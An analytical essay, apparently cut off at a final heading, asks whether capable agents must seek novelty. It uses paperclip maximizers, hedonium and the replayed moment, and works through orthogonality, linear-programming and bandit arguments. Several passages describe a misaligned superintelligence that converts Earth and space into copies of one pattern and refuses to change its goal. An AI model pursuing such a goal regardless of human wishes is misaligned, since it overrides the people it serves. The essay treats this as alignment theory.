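# Optimizers that repeat one pattern forever, and what they show about whether advanced agents seek novelty

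## The expectation of curiosity and the three cases against it

An optimizer is an agent that picks, from the options it can find, the one that scores highest by its goal. For some goals, that option is to make copies of one thing for as long as matter and energy last. This is usually called tiling, which means filling the available space, time or matter with copies of one pattern. (Work on self-modifying AI uses "tiling agents" differently, for agents that build successors which reason and decide by the same standards as their makers.) Discussions of advanced AI and the far future keep returning to three imagined optimizers that do this. The first wants only paperclips. The second wants as much pleasure as possible and turns everything in reach into hedonium, matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per unit of resources. The third has nearly every human value but no dislike of repetition,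 and it replays a single best moment forever.

Writers mostly use these agents as counterexamples to the common expectation that any sufficiently capable mind will be curious, like new things and tire of old ones. If that expectation is right, no very intelligent agent would settle for an endless row of identical objects.

### Who expects curiosity, and why

Elon Musk gave a well-known version of the expectation in July 2023, when he presented his AI company xAI. He planned to train its models to be "maximally curious". He thought such an AI would be "pro-humanity" because "humanity is just much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). CMSWire reports a broader remark from the same talk, that humanity is much more interesting "to a super intelligence". Taken literally, this remark covers any superintelligence, whatever its makers trained it to do, though Musk may have meant only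 curious ones.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who did early work on artificial curiosity, writes in Scientific American's *Falling Walls* that "many curious AIs that invent their own goals" will quickly improve themselves. He is less confident than Musk that this curiosity will protect people. He says some of these machines will stay fascinated with life, "at least as long as they don't fully understand it", but most will find other things more interesting. Both men expect advanced AI to be curious, and this section examines only that expectation.

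The most common argument for expecting curiosity in advanced agents is that minds need it in order to work. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who argue against building superintelligence, describe this argument in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the argument, a mind that never departs from its routine learns nothing, and much useful information does not look useful beforehand. A creature that doesn't enjoy investigating odd things will miss that information, and might even die for lack of it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept most of this, but they deny that a capable mind must enjoy looking for information just because it must look for it. An agent could investigate odd things simply because it has learned from experience that doing so is useful.

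A related argument holds that boredom evolved in humans because it was useful, so selection should eliminate minds without it. The technologist who posts as Beff Jezos, a voice of the "effective accelerationism" movement, made a similar claim in June 2022, saying that anyone who thinks an AI could spread through the galaxy while spending most of its resources on useless objects does not understand intelligence. But selection requires rivals, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, thought that the first superintelligence would quite possibly have none. Even among rivals, an agent that wants paperclips has as much reason to learn physics and build good defences as an agent that loves learning, because knowledge and defences both help it get paperclips.

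Another argument is that a superintelligence would see that endless repetition is worthless and change its goal. Whether it would depends on what goals are and how agents choose them, so some definitions are needed first.

### Three strengths of the claim

People who expect curiosity make three different claims. The universal claim is that every sufficiently capable agent seeks novelty, the majority claim is that most possible capable agents do, and the forecast is that the AI systems people are likely to build will. Jezos seems to hold the universal claim, while Schmidhuber's sentence is a forecast. Someone who calls curiosity a "convergent trait", meaning one that agents with very different goals or origins come to share, could mean any of the three.

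A single coherent counterexample refutes the universal claim, however unlikely anyone is to build it, but it does not affect the majority claim. In the same way, the number 2 refutes "every prime is odd" but not "most primes are odd." To attack the majority claim, a critic needs some way of counting or weighting possible minds. Yudkowsky asserts the opposite of the majority claim in *Value is Fragile* (2009), where he writes that the "vast majority" of possible optimizers would explore only as much as was efficient and then repeat the best thing found. This may well be true, but imagining one such agent, or three, cannot establish it.

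The forecast is harder still to refute with these examples, because it depends on how developers train their systems and what that training produces. Even Yudkowsky and Soares accept that language models may come to want some useful habits for their own sake, as humans did. Musk's plan doesn't depend on any general truth about minds, because he can try to build a curious machine, and a paperclip maximizer is not evidence that he would fail.

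The paperclip maximizer is a counterexample to the claim that all advanced agents seek novelty only if its description is coherent, meaning that an agent could be both very capable and indifferent to novelty. If capability somehow required a love of new things, "superintelligent paperclip maximizer" would describe nothing, like "largest prime number", and the universal claim would stand.

### Goals, and whether intelligence fixes them

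A terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental value is something it wants only because it helps to get something else. For example, people open car doors to get into cars, and they wouldn't mind skipping that step if they could get in another way. Human curiosity is partly instrumental, since knowledge is useful, but people also seek discoveries they don't expect to use. Yudkowsky argues in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) that humans first evolved a taste for novelty because it led them to explore, and that they now want a "steady trickle of novelty" for its own sake.

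Novelty-seeking means choosing new experiences or discoveries over repeated ones, either for their own sake or as a means to something else. The universal claim therefore has two readings. The weaker is that every capable agent will at some stage seek new knowledge as a means. The paperclip maximizer is not a counterexample to this, because it has to do a great deal of research before it can make paperclips well. The three cases apply to the stronger reading, that every capable agent values novelty in itself and so never stops seeking it.

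A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent with a utility function estimates the expected score of each available action and takes the action with the highest expected score. The function can be complicated. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants 200 unrelated things, including an odd sort of symmetry and code that uses memory elegantly, and adds them all into one score. The definition does not include pleasure, pain or boredom. An agent could have them, but it can also choose well without them, as the chess program Stockfish does when it beats the best human players.

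According to the orthogonality thesis, the function could contain more or less anything, even in a very intelligent agent. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, treats intelligence and final goals (another name for terminal values) as independent axes, so more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, "with some caveats". Yudkowsky's version includes more claims. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016), in a response, quotes him as saying that intelligence can serve any compact goal, that means-end reasoning can serve a freely chosen end, that AIs are not automatically nice, and that moral internalism (roughly, the view that whoever grasps a moral truth is thereby moved to act on it) is false. Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, found the rest too full of jargon to judge, and assumed that the statements were all about equivalent. They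 are not equivalent, because AIs could fail to be automatically nice even if high intelligence did rule out many goals, including making paperclips.

Using a paperclip maximizer to prove the thesis would be circular, since anyone who doubts the thesis also doubts that such an agent could exist. The real support comes from asking how an agent could reason its way out of its goal. Bostrom's 2003 paper gives the core of the argument. An agent judges its options, including changing its goal, by the goals it has at the time. If it wants X and expects that coming to want Y would lead to less X, it rates the change poorly and does not make it.

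Yudkowsky and Soares consider an AI that wants only titanium cubes. It can correctly predict that if it rebuilt itself to pursue happiness, it would be happy and would never want to go back. But it can also predict that the rebuilt version would spend resources on happiness that could have gone into cubes. Fewer cubes means a lower score, so it declines. They compare this to a human offered a pill that creates an obsession with titanium cubes. After swallowing it, the person would beg to keep the obsession, but that is hardly a reason to swallow it. The same reasoning applies to the hope that a superintelligence would notice how worthless its repetition is. The repetition is worthless by human standards, but the superintelligence would judge it by its own standard, which scores the repetition highest.

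This argument has two limits. First, Bostrom restricts it to agents with a definite goal structure and a clearly identifiable top goal, and says that humans may not fit because their drives shift and compete. Whether trained AI systems fit depends on what those systems are like. Second, the thesis is only about which combinations are possible. It could be true even if nearly every mind that anyone actually builds turns out curious, so on its own it counts only against the claim that every advanced agent is curious.

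### The paperclip maximizer

The paperclip maximizer is an imagined agent whose only terminal value is the number of paperclips, or of some equally pointless small object. Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, makes the goal exact: utility is linear in the number of paperclips times the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. If paperclip number *i* lasts *tᵢ* seconds, the score is

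U = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ.

Each additional paperclip-second adds the same amount to U, and no term in U rewards a new design. The agent only has to prefer, of any two actions it has evaluated, the one it expects to lead to more paperclips, so it does not need perfect foresight. It would learn, invent and explore as long as that raised U, and would otherwise turn matter into paperclips by the best method it knew.

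Yudkowsky and Bostrom both shared the idea publicly in 2003. The earliest dated statement found so far is in a message Yudkowsky sent on 11 March to the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology, which mentions in passing a pure computational intelligence that makes endless paperclips. Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that ran from 28 July to 2 August, and it was on his website by 5 August. The paper describes a superintelligence with a single, "completely arbitrary" goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Yudkowsky's message came more than four months before the conference, but that does not quite settle who thought of the idea first, since Bostrom must have written the paper some time before he presented it. Yudkowsky remembers sending an even earlier, more detailed message, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find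 it. Searches of the likely archives have not found it.

The two men also became associated with different accounts of how such an agent might arise. In Bostrom's familiar account, well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing the goal system and create a superintelligence whose top goal really is to make paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. AI safety researchers call this an outer alignment failure, meaning that people gave the system the wrong goal.

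In the other story, developers train a system towards a goal that has nothing to do with paperclips, but the system learns a different goal that looks arbitrary from outside. Once it is powerful enough, it searches for the arrangement of matter that scores highest per gram by the learned goal. This happens to be a tiny molecular shape, something like a paperclip, and the system fills space with it. The mismatch between the intended goal and the learned one is called an inner alignment failure. According to *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an entry in the LessWrong forum's wiki, Yudkowsky has since said that he intended this lesson, and the entry's new name reflects it. The surviving 2003 message is too brief to confirm or refute his account.

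The argument about curiosity depends on which story one has in mind. In the factory story, someone gave the machine a repetitive goal, so its repetition is not very surprising. The molecular story is more troubling for anyone who expects curiosity, because the repetition results from optimization even though no one asked for copies of anything. But that story makes a further assumption, that training produces goals that one small pattern satisfies best, and whether it does is an empirical question. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar example, an AI devoted to cheesecake, but say they expect real systems to have wildly complex preferences rather than be so single-minded.

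### Hedonium

Hedonium starts from something that people do value. An optimizer whose only terminal value is the total amount of pleasure in the universe would look for the physical arrangement that yields the most pleasure per unit of resources, then make as much of it as it could. Human lives would use the material inefficiently. Yudkowsky used the older word "orgasmium" in *In Praise of Boredom*, where he suggests that aliens with no fear of life becoming too simple and repetitive might collapse themselves into it. The optimizer itself may feel nothing, and the minds it makes need never be bored, since boredom would reduce the total pleasure. Unlike paperclips, hedonium also has defenders. One reader replied to Yudkowsky's post that they saw no reason to refuse the collapse once people had met their other obligations, such as preventing suffering.

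### The replayed moment

The replayed moment keeps far more of human value than a single pleasure does. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine a mind that has almost all human values and lacks only boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds one "highly optimized experience" and replays it forever, as far as its influence can reach. The experience might be rich, and a human might be glad to have it once. Because the mind shares nearly all other human values, this case tests whether a love of novelty comes with them. The case of an agent that wants only paperclips cannot test this.

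## Why some goals are best met by filling space with one pattern

The paperclip maximizer, the maker of hedonium and the mind that replays one moment have very different goals, but each has a limited stock of matter and energy and must decide what to make from it. The same simple arithmetic applies to all three, and working through it in full shows which goals lead to endless copies and which don't.

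### One scarce resource

Suppose an agent can make any of *n* patterns. A pattern here is anything the agent could copy, such as a kind of paperclip, a kind of experience, or something much larger. Each copy of pattern *i* adds *vᵢ* to the agent's score and uses *cᵢ* joules of energy. After paying for its research, factories and defences, the agent has *B* joules left. It chooses how many copies of each pattern to make, *x₁*, *x₂*, …, *xₙ*, so as to get the highest value of

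v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + vₙxₙ

without overspending, so that

c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ ≤ B.

This is an additive goal, meaning one whose score for the whole world is the sum of the scores for its separate parts.

The solution depends only on value per joule, *vᵢ/cᵢ*. If *r* is the highest of these ratios, no joule can add more than *r* to the score, so no plan can score more than *r* × *B*. The agent reaches that ceiling if it spends everything on the pattern with ratio *r*, and falls short if it spends anything on a pattern with a lower ratio.

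Suppose pattern X yields 1.01 units of value per joule and pattern Y yields 1.00. With a million joules, an agent that makes only X scores 1,010,000, while one that divides its energy evenly scores 1,005,000. The 1% advantage is enough reason to make no Y at all. Each joule moved from X to Y loses 0.01 units, however many have already been moved, because under an additive goal the millionth copy of X is worth as much as the first. An advantage of one part in a billion would have the same effect, provided the agent could measure it. The agent is indifferent between mixing the patterns and making only one of them only if their yields are exactly equal.

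Yudkowsky's exact version of the paperclip maximizer's goal multiplies the number of clips by the time each one lasts, so the agent has to consider durability as well as number. Suppose metal is the scarce resource. A plain clip weighs one gram and lasts a billion years, and a clip with a protective coating weighs 1.5 grams and lasts two billion. The plain clip yields a billion clip-years per gram and the coated one about 1.33 billion, so the agent makes only coated clips, although it ends up with a third fewer clips than if it made plain ones.

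*The Saturation View* (2026), a draft on population ethics from the research organization Forethought, applies the same reasoning to digital minds. A civilization that could copy minds perfectly and cared only about levels of welfare would look for the life with the most value per unit of resource, then produce essentially nothing else.

### Several scarce resources

Iron, cooling, or room might run short as well as energy. A pattern that uses little energy could need a lot of iron, and in that case a mixture of patterns can beat any single one.

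Suppose the agent has a million joules and a million grams of iron. Pattern P needs 2 joules and 1 gram, pattern Q needs 1 joule and 2 grams, and a copy of either is worth 3 points. If the agent makes only P, it runs out of energy after 500,000 copies, with half its iron unused, and scores 1.5 million. If it makes 333,333 of each, it uses up both resources and scores about 2 million.

A third pattern, R, needs 1.5 joules and 1.5 grams. Two copies of R use exactly as much as one P and one Q. If R is worth 2.9, the two copies are worth 5.8 and the P and Q together are worth 6, so the agent makes no R. If R is worth 3.1, it makes R and nothing else. The agent doesn't gain by making all three at either value.

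This is an instance of a standard result in linear programming, the mathematics of maximizing a weighted sum under limits that are also weighted sums. With *m* binding resource limits, some best plan uses at most *m* patterns. *Basic solutions*, a set of mathematics notes from the University of Bristol, contains a short proof:

1. Out of all the best plans, take one that uses the fewest patterns, and suppose that it uses more than *m*.
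2. Each pattern's needs form a list of *m* numbers. More than *m* such lists always contain some redundancy (they are "linearly dependent"). The agent can therefore make a little more of some patterns and a little less of others without changing its total use of any resource, as it can by swapping two Rs for a P and a Q.
3. This swap cannot change the score. If it raised the score, the plan was not a best one, and if it lowered the score, the reverse swap would raise it.
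4. The agent can therefore go on swapping, at no loss, until it makes zero copies of some pattern. That leaves a best plan with fewer patterns, which contradicts the first step.

The bound allows some variety, though not much compared with the size of the universe. If an agent couldn't turn one chemical element into another, the supply of each of the ninety or so natural elements might be a separate limit. At least one optimal plan would still need only about ninety patterns, plus perhaps a few more for energy and other limits, and could repeat them across billions of galaxies.

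Differences between places add more patterns. A pattern that runs on starlight may do best close to a star, while one that computes more efficiently in the cold may do best far out. Suppose X yields 1.01 per joule near a star but 0.98 in deep space, and Y yields 1.00 in both. The agent then makes X near stars and Y everywhere else. If energy can't travel between the two regions, each has its own budget, which counts as another limit in the theorem. With many kinds of site there could be many patterns, perhaps a long series of designs that differ slightly with the local temperature.

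Whether to call the result tiling is partly a matter of taste, but all of its variety comes from differences in physical conditions. Two sites with the same conditions get the same pattern, whereas an agent that valued variety would have a reason to make them different.

Designing a new pattern takes resources, which gives an agent a reason to repeat one it already has. Simon Knutsson points out that Carl Shulman's thesis that pleasure and pain can be equally energy-efficient concerns the energy that optimized hardware uses, and leaves out the cost and difficulty of producing the hardware and its software. An agent has to design a pattern only once, however many copies it makes. It may therefore skip a pattern that would suit one small region slightly better, because the gain would not justify the design work.

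### Diminishing returns

Many things are worth less the more of them one already has. This may prevent tiling, depending on whether returns diminish on the total or on each type separately.

Suppose the agent's score is the square root of the total value it produces. With a million joules, making only X now scores √1,010,000, about 1,005.0, and the even split scores √1,005,000, about 1,002.5. Making only X still scores higher because a larger number always has a larger square root. The same is true of any other function that keeps rising with the total. An agent may care less about each extra paperclip than the one before and still have no better use for the next gram of metal than making another. This changes if the function stops rising. If an agent wants a million paperclips and no more, then once it is sure it has them, its goal gives it no reason to prefer any particular use for the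 remaining matter.

Diminishing returns per type means that each further copy of the same kind of thing adds less to the score than the one before. Suppose the agent takes the square root of the value from X, takes the square root of the value from Y, and adds the two. If it spends *x* joules on X and *y* on Y, its score is

√(1.01x) + √(1.00y).

It should move energy between X and Y until the last joule spent on each adds the same amount. This happens when *x/y* = 1.01, with about 50.25% of the budget going to X and 49.75% to Y. The mixture scores about 1,418, against 1,005 for X alone. X's 1% advantage, which gave it the whole budget before, now shifts only about a quarter of one percent of the budget from an even split.

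An agent like this also gains by finding new types, so it has a continuing reason to look for them that the paperclip maximizer doesn't have. If it knows *k* types and can make one unit of any of them per joule, its best score with B joules is √(k × B). With a million joules, it scores at most 1,000 if it knows one type and 10,000 if it knows a hundred.

The square root is an extreme choice, because the first tiny amount of any type is worth an enormous amount per joule, so every type gets something. Forethought, which uses diminishing returns per type to build a moral theory that gives weight to variety, prefers curves that stay almost straight until there are a great many similar things. One of its examples is

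φ(x) = x / (1 + xᵏ)^(1/k),

which rises towards 1 but never reaches it. With *k* = 10, the curve is within about one part in 10,000 of a straight line even at half its maximum. Suppose that X and Y each have a curve of this kind, with the same maximum, and that X keeps its 1% advantage. The agent then makes only X until X has reached about 62% of the most it could ever contribute, and only after that is a joule of Y worth more than another joule of X. With a budget too small to reach that point, it behaves exactly like an agent with an additive goal. Diminishing returns per type therefore break tiling only when the budget is large enough to reach the bend in the curve.

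How finely the goal divides things into types also matters. If two paperclips with different serial numbers counted as different types, an agent could avoid diminishing returns with almost no effort by scratching a new number on each clip. Forethought prevents this by letting each thing count partly towards types that resemble it. Its toy model has nine types in a three-by-three grid. A copy of any of the eight outer types adds to its own cell and to the neighbouring cells, and a cell that has received an amount *x* contributes *x*/(*x* + 1) to the total, which is always less than 1. Each outer cell has at most five neighbours, so the total for a world with copies of only one outer type stays below 6 however many copies it holds, while the total for a varied world can approach 9.

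### Goals about the whole

Diminishing returns per type are one example of a broader class of goals, in which the value of one part of the world depends on the other parts. An agent might want one copy of every possible thousand-page book, or the tallest tower that physics allows. The value of each brick in the tower depends on where the other bricks are. The argument for tiling starts by assuming that each pattern has a fixed value per joule, so it fails for these goals.

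Goals that aren't additive don't always lead to variety. An agent that wants the largest possible perfect crystal cares about the arrangement of the whole, and the best arrangement is one small unit repeated in every direction. An agent that wants the highest average pleasure would make only the best experience, since any lesser one would lower the average, though it might see no reason to make the best one more than once.

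Sometimes an interaction between parts only changes which pattern the agent repeats. If a lock and its key are worthless without each other, the goal is additive over pairs rather than over individual locks and keys, so the agent fills space with pairs.

### Uncertainty about which pattern is valuable

An agent may not know which pattern scores highest by its goal. A maker of hedonium, for instance, could be unsure which physical process produces the most pleasure. If value simply adds up and the agent can't learn anything more, it should still choose one pattern, even though making some of each looks prudent.

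Suppose there is a 60% chance that only X has value and a 40% chance that only Y does, and that whichever has value is worth one unit per joule. The expected value of a joule is then 0.6 units if used for X and 0.4 if used for Y. Using a million joules for X alone gives an expected score of 600,000, while splitting them evenly between X and Y gives 500,000. Uncertainty changes the value per joule of each pattern, but the problem is otherwise the same as before.

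Philosophers have examined the same question for charitable giving. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, considers a donor with $200 and two charities. Each $100 does either 1 or 2 units of good, depending on how effective the charity turns out to be. If *p* is the probability that charity A is the more effective sort and *q* is the probability that charity B is, the expected gains are

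- 2 + 2p for giving everything to A,
- 2 + 2q for giving everything to B,
- 2 + p + q for giving half to each.

The last figure is always halfway between the other two, so splitting can never beat both. Snowden (2019) also concludes in *Should we give to more than one charity?* that donors in simple cases do best by giving to one charity, though he allows that there may be reasons to split in realistic cases.

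*The one charity theorem*, a short informal proof, reaches a similar conclusion for small donors. A small donor barely changes any charity's situation, so the good done is nearly proportional to the amount given, even if larger donations would have diminishing returns. The donor should therefore give everything to the charity where an extra dollar does the most good. The paperclip maximizer doesn't need this approximation, because its goal is exactly linear by definition. But an agent that is rebuilding galaxies makes very large changes, and if its goal has diminishing returns for each type of thing it makes, it may well reach the point where they matter. The argument for backing one charity is therefore not a good reason to think that a person's values, with unlimited means, would favour one pattern.

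Uncertainty also changes the earlier result about the square root of the total. If the agent that is 60% confident in X is scored by the square root of the total value, making only X gives it an expected score of 0.6 × 1,000 = 600. Spending about 69% of its energy on X and 31% on Y raises that to about 721, because the mixture avoids a 40% chance of producing nothing of value. So with diminishing returns on the total, tiling is still the best choice when the agent knows what is valuable, but not always when it doesn't.

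Hedging helps only when the uncertainty affects every copy of X at once. If each copy instead had an independent 60% chance of working, about 60% of a trillion copies would almost certainly work, and the agent would have nothing to hedge against.

Buchak defends another reason to split. In her theory, a rational agent may give a gain less weight than its probability if the gain comes only in the better outcomes. For example, it might give a 50% chance a weight of 0.25. Suppose that exactly one of the two charities is the more effective sort, and that each is equally likely to be. Giving everything to A then yields either 2 or 4, which the agent values at 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 2.5, while splitting yields a certain 3. An agent that maximizes expected value rates both options at 3. Snowden rejects such caution in choices that affect other people's welfare. Whoever is right about the ethics, an agent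 that followed Buchak's rule might mix its patterns out of caution, even if it had no liking for novelty.

The agents in these examples can't learn anything more. If they could, it might be worth making some Y as an experiment, or saving energy until they knew which pattern was better.

### The size of the tile

Nothing in the allocation problem requires the repeated pattern to be small, though the word "tiling" and the paperclip example suggest that it is. The agent picks whatever size gives the most value per unit of resource.

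If a goal gives one point for each object, whatever its size, the best object is the smallest that still qualifies, which is why people who discuss arbitrary goals often imagine molecular shapes. If objects score in proportion to their mass, the agent has no reason to prefer small ones. If large objects score disproportionately more than small ones, the repeated pattern will be large.

People who write about hedonium imagine quite different tiles. *Hedonium is AI Alignment*, which defends hedonium as the proper aim for AI, describes a universe full of devices that each simulate an enlightened monk at peak bliss. *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future* starts with something closer to ordinary life, in which simulated people meet, learn skills and make art, then contrasts this with whatever would maximize pleasure, which need not resemble it. Which picture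 is more accurate depends on what produces the most pleasure per joule, and no one knows how much machinery pleasure requires. The tile may be tiny if a small circuit can feel bliss, but it will be much bigger if pleasure needs memories, expectations and other people.

Suppose that company does help. A solitary mind uses 10 joules and produces 10 units of pleasure. A village of a hundred minds uses 1,100 joules, because it needs a shared environment, but produces 1,300 units, because the villagers enjoy one another. The village produces about 1.18 units per joule, compared with 1.00 for the solitary mind, so the agent fills space with copies of the village. Each copy contains a hundred different people, perhaps with long and eventful histories. They could be as curious as any human and might never notice a repetition, but the optimizer that built the villages would still have stopped looking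 for anything new to build.

By the same reasoning, the tile could be a whole civilization. But if the tile fills all the space the agent can reach, there is only one copy and nothing repeats. Any plan consists of one copy of itself, so saying that an agent tiles is meaningful only if its tile is much smaller than the space available.

An agent can't always make a fraction of a tile, which matters more when tiles are large. Suppose it has only 10 joules, a copy of X takes 6 joules and is worth 6.06, and a copy of Y takes 5 joules and is worth 5. One X leaves 4 joules that the agent can't use, while two Ys use all 10 and are worth 10, so Y is the better choice even though X has more value per joule. With a million joules, the leftover hardly matters and X is better. An agent whose tile was a galaxy-sized civilization might similarly have leftover resources that it could only use for something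 smaller.

If each repetition of a type adds less value, it matters whether the types are of whole lives or of experiences and other events within a life. Forethought leans towards the latter. If whole lives were the unit, an agent could create trillions of lives that differed in many ways but all contained the same perfect afternoon, without the repeated afternoon reducing their value. If experiences were the unit, that afternoon would be worth less each time it recurred, but the agent could still make many copies of one life if that life were varied enough.

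### When tiling is the best plan

Together, the conditions below are enough to make tiling the best plan. Not all of them are necessary, as the perfect crystal shows, and how many goals meet them is a separate question.

- The score for the world is the sum of the scores for its separate parts, or rises whenever that sum does.
- A part scores the same however many others like it exist, and wherever they are.
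- The parts are small compared with the resources available, so that the best plan has room for many copies.
- Few resources run short, and conditions are similar from place to place. (With one scarce resource and identical sites, a single pattern is enough.)
- One pattern yields more per unit of the scarce resource than any other, by however little.
- The agent either knows which pattern that is or ranks uncertain plans by the expected value of the plain sum.
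- Nothing the agent could still learn would be worth the cost of finding out.

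## Why exploration gives way to repetition

At first, an agent doesn't know which pattern is best to copy or how best to make it, so it has to do some research before repeating anything. It must choose between exploration (spending resources to find better options) and exploitation (using the best option it already knows). Since even a paperclip maximizer has to explore, someone who expects advanced agents to be curious might hope that it can never stop exploring.

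### How long a paperclip maximizer searches

Yudkowsky rejects this hope in *In Praise of Boredom*. He expects a paperclip maximizer to spend some resources looking for better ways to make clips or harvest stars, and the rest harvesting and manufacturing with the most efficient method it has found so far. It would do a lot of research early on, because a better method improves all the work still to come, and it might gather material for a long time before making its first clip. As research yielded less, the agent would do less of it, until it did almost nothing but make clips by one method.

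Humans explore partly because repetition bores them. Yudkowsky thinks boredom is only one way to drive exploration, and not the most efficient. He compares the human taste for novelty to sex, which people enjoy even when they use contraception. An ideal agent could work out whether searching further was worthwhile, and might do much of its exploring by abstract reasoning rather than by trying things. He imagines aliens who devote their whole civilization to playing the most exciting level of the most exciting video game they have found, while machines without feelings look for a better one.

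The argument depends on research having diminishing returns. Suppose each round of research uses 1% of an agent's remaining resources and may yield a method that is 10% more productive. The chance of success halves with each round. If a round succeeds with probability *p*, it multiplies the agent's expected output by 0.99 × (1 + 0.1*p*).

| Round | Chance of success | Expected output multiplied by |
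|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1.040 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1.015 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1.002 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 0.996 |

A round of research is worth running only if it has at least a 10.1% chance of success. The first three rounds meet that threshold and the fourth does not, so the agent stops after three and puts the remaining 97% of its resources into the best method it has. The research is the right choice because the agent makes 5.7% more clips on average than it would with none, even though about a third of the time all three rounds fail and it makes 3% fewer.

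Looking one round ahead gives the right answer here only because the chances of success keep falling. If the fourth round also opened up a new field, in which a fifth round had a 1/2 chance of success, the two rounds together would multiply expected output by about 1.036. A good researcher will sometimes do work that isn't worthwhile on its own because it may open up better work later.

How much research an agent should do also depends on how long it can use the results. *Gittins Index Theorem* (Kesselheim, 2018) describes a company that makes a profit of 10 units a year. Spending all its profits on research for five years would give it a 50% chance of raising its annual profit to 11 units. If the owner cares equally about every year, the research is worthwhile only if the company has more than 105 years left. Yudkowsky wonders whether people tolerate more repetition as they age because they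 have less time to use what they discover. A paperclip maximizer with billions of years ahead of it should do far more research than any human company.

An agent with more energy can do more research and still devote a larger share of its energy to one method. Suppose each round of research uses a fixed 10,000 joules instead of 1% of what is left. An agent with a million joules again stops after three rounds, having used 3% of its energy. An agent with a billion joules continues for 13 rounds, until the chance of a 10% improvement has fallen to about 1 in 8,000, but those rounds use only 0.013% of its energy.

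### The price of an unknown option

Exploring well can look a lot like curiosity. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) gives an example based on a problem by the economist Martin Weitzman. An agent has a prize worth 10 and may open one or both of two closed boxes, at a cost of 1 each, but it can keep only one prize. Box 1 contains a prize worth 14 with probability 1/2, and box 2 contains a prize worth 18 with probability 1/5. Each box is otherwise empty.

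On average, box 2 is worth only 2.6 after the cost of opening it. The best plan is nevertheless to open it first, because the agent can ignore an empty box and keep its 10. To compare the boxes, the agent asks how large a sure prize would have to be to make opening each one exactly break even. If *G* is that prize, then

- for box 1, (14 − G)/2 = 1, so G = 12,
- for box 2, (18 − G)/5 = 1, so G = 13.

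This number is the box's Gittins index. The agent opens the box with the highest index as long as that index exceeds the best prize it already has. So it opens box 2, stops if it finds 18, and otherwise opens box 1. This plan is worth 11.4 on average, compared with 11.3 if it starts with box 1 and 10 if it opens nothing. The agent stops as soon as opening another box isn't worth the cost, though an observer might take it for a gambler or an explorer because it already holds a good prize when it pays the cost of opening a box that is probably empty.

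In a bandit problem, the agent chooses again and again among options whose payoffs it doesn't fully know. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". Here a machine's Gittins index is the sure payment per pull that would leave the agent indifferent between taking that payment forever and trying the machine, with the freedom to switch to the payment later. Suppose a machine pays 1 on every pull with probability *p* and otherwise never pays. A single pull reveals which. If each payoff counts γ times as much as the one before, the index is

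G = p / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

With *p* = 0.1, the index is about 0.53 when γ = 0.9 and about 0.92 when γ = 0.99. The more patient agent would therefore give up a sure payment of 0.9 to test a machine that is 90% likely to be worthless. If the machine doesn't pay, the agent goes back to the sure payment permanently.

Always choosing the option with the highest index is the best plan if the options are independent and change only when the agent uses them. Scully and Terenin warn that this theorem is fragile. It can fail if one option carries information about another, as experiments in science usually do. A paperclip maximizer would face a much messier problem, so the index only illustrates how an agent can calculate the value of exploring without liking it.

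### Settling on the wrong option

Even an agent that explores as well as possible may never find out which option is best. Suppose one slot machine pays 0.5 on every pull. A second machine pays 1 on 80% of pulls if it is good and on 20% of pulls if it is bad, and the agent thinks the two cases are equally likely. The agent values a payoff 90% as much as the same payoff one pull earlier.

The agent should start with the second machine, because a pull is worth 0.5 on average and also gives it information. Each payout multiplies the odds that the machine is good by four, and each failure divides them by four. Under the best plan, the agent gives up on the machine once failures outnumber payouts by two, when the odds are 16 to 1 against its being good. Another pull would then reduce expected payoff by about 0.26, and even if it showed for certain whether the machine is good, that information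 would be worth only about 0.16.

The agent always abandons a bad machine eventually, but with probability 1/16 it also abandons a good one because of bad luck early on. It then never returns to the better machine, because playing the one with the sure payoff gives it no new information about the other and so no reason to go back.

The economist Michael Rothschild found this effect in a model of a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price and can learn only by trying different prices (*A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, 1974). Even a firm that "optimally experiments" may end up charging the wrong price and never discover its mistake, according to the American Economic Association's *Michael Rothschild, Distinguished Fellow 2005*.

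*Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) gives an example of how a seller can get stuck on one price. At price *p*, each customer buys with probability either 1.4 − 0.9*p* or 0.8 − 0.3*p*, and the seller doesn't know which. The best price is about 0.78 in the first case and 1.33 in the second. At a price of 1, half of all customers buy in either case, so sales at that price can't show the seller which case is true. A seller who thinks the second case is twice as likely as the first, and always maximizes expected revenue from the next customer, will charge exactly 1. Since the resulting sales never change that belief, the seller will keep charging 1 and losing 6% to 8% of the possible revenue.

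That seller is short-sighted, but Andrew McLennan proved in 1984 that a seller with an optimal long-term plan can also get stuck at such a price. Harrison and colleagues point out that his result depends on discounting, which means that the seller values later revenue less than earlier revenue. They drop discounting and give two modified versions of the short-sighted rule, each of which leads the seller to the right price. Under either version, the seller's total expected loss from not knowing demand at the start stays below a fixed amount, however many customers come. The seller therefore charges a badly wrong price only a limited number of times on average, and almost always charges close to the best price.

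Yudkowsky's paperclip maximizer doesn't discount the future. It values a paperclip in a trillion years as much as one today, so it has more reason than Rothschild's seller to double-check its method and is less likely to settle on a bad one. It could still face something like discounting if its resources decayed while it waited. But an agent that avoids the seller's mistake doesn't value variety any more than one that makes it, and just repeats a better method.

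### The best loop

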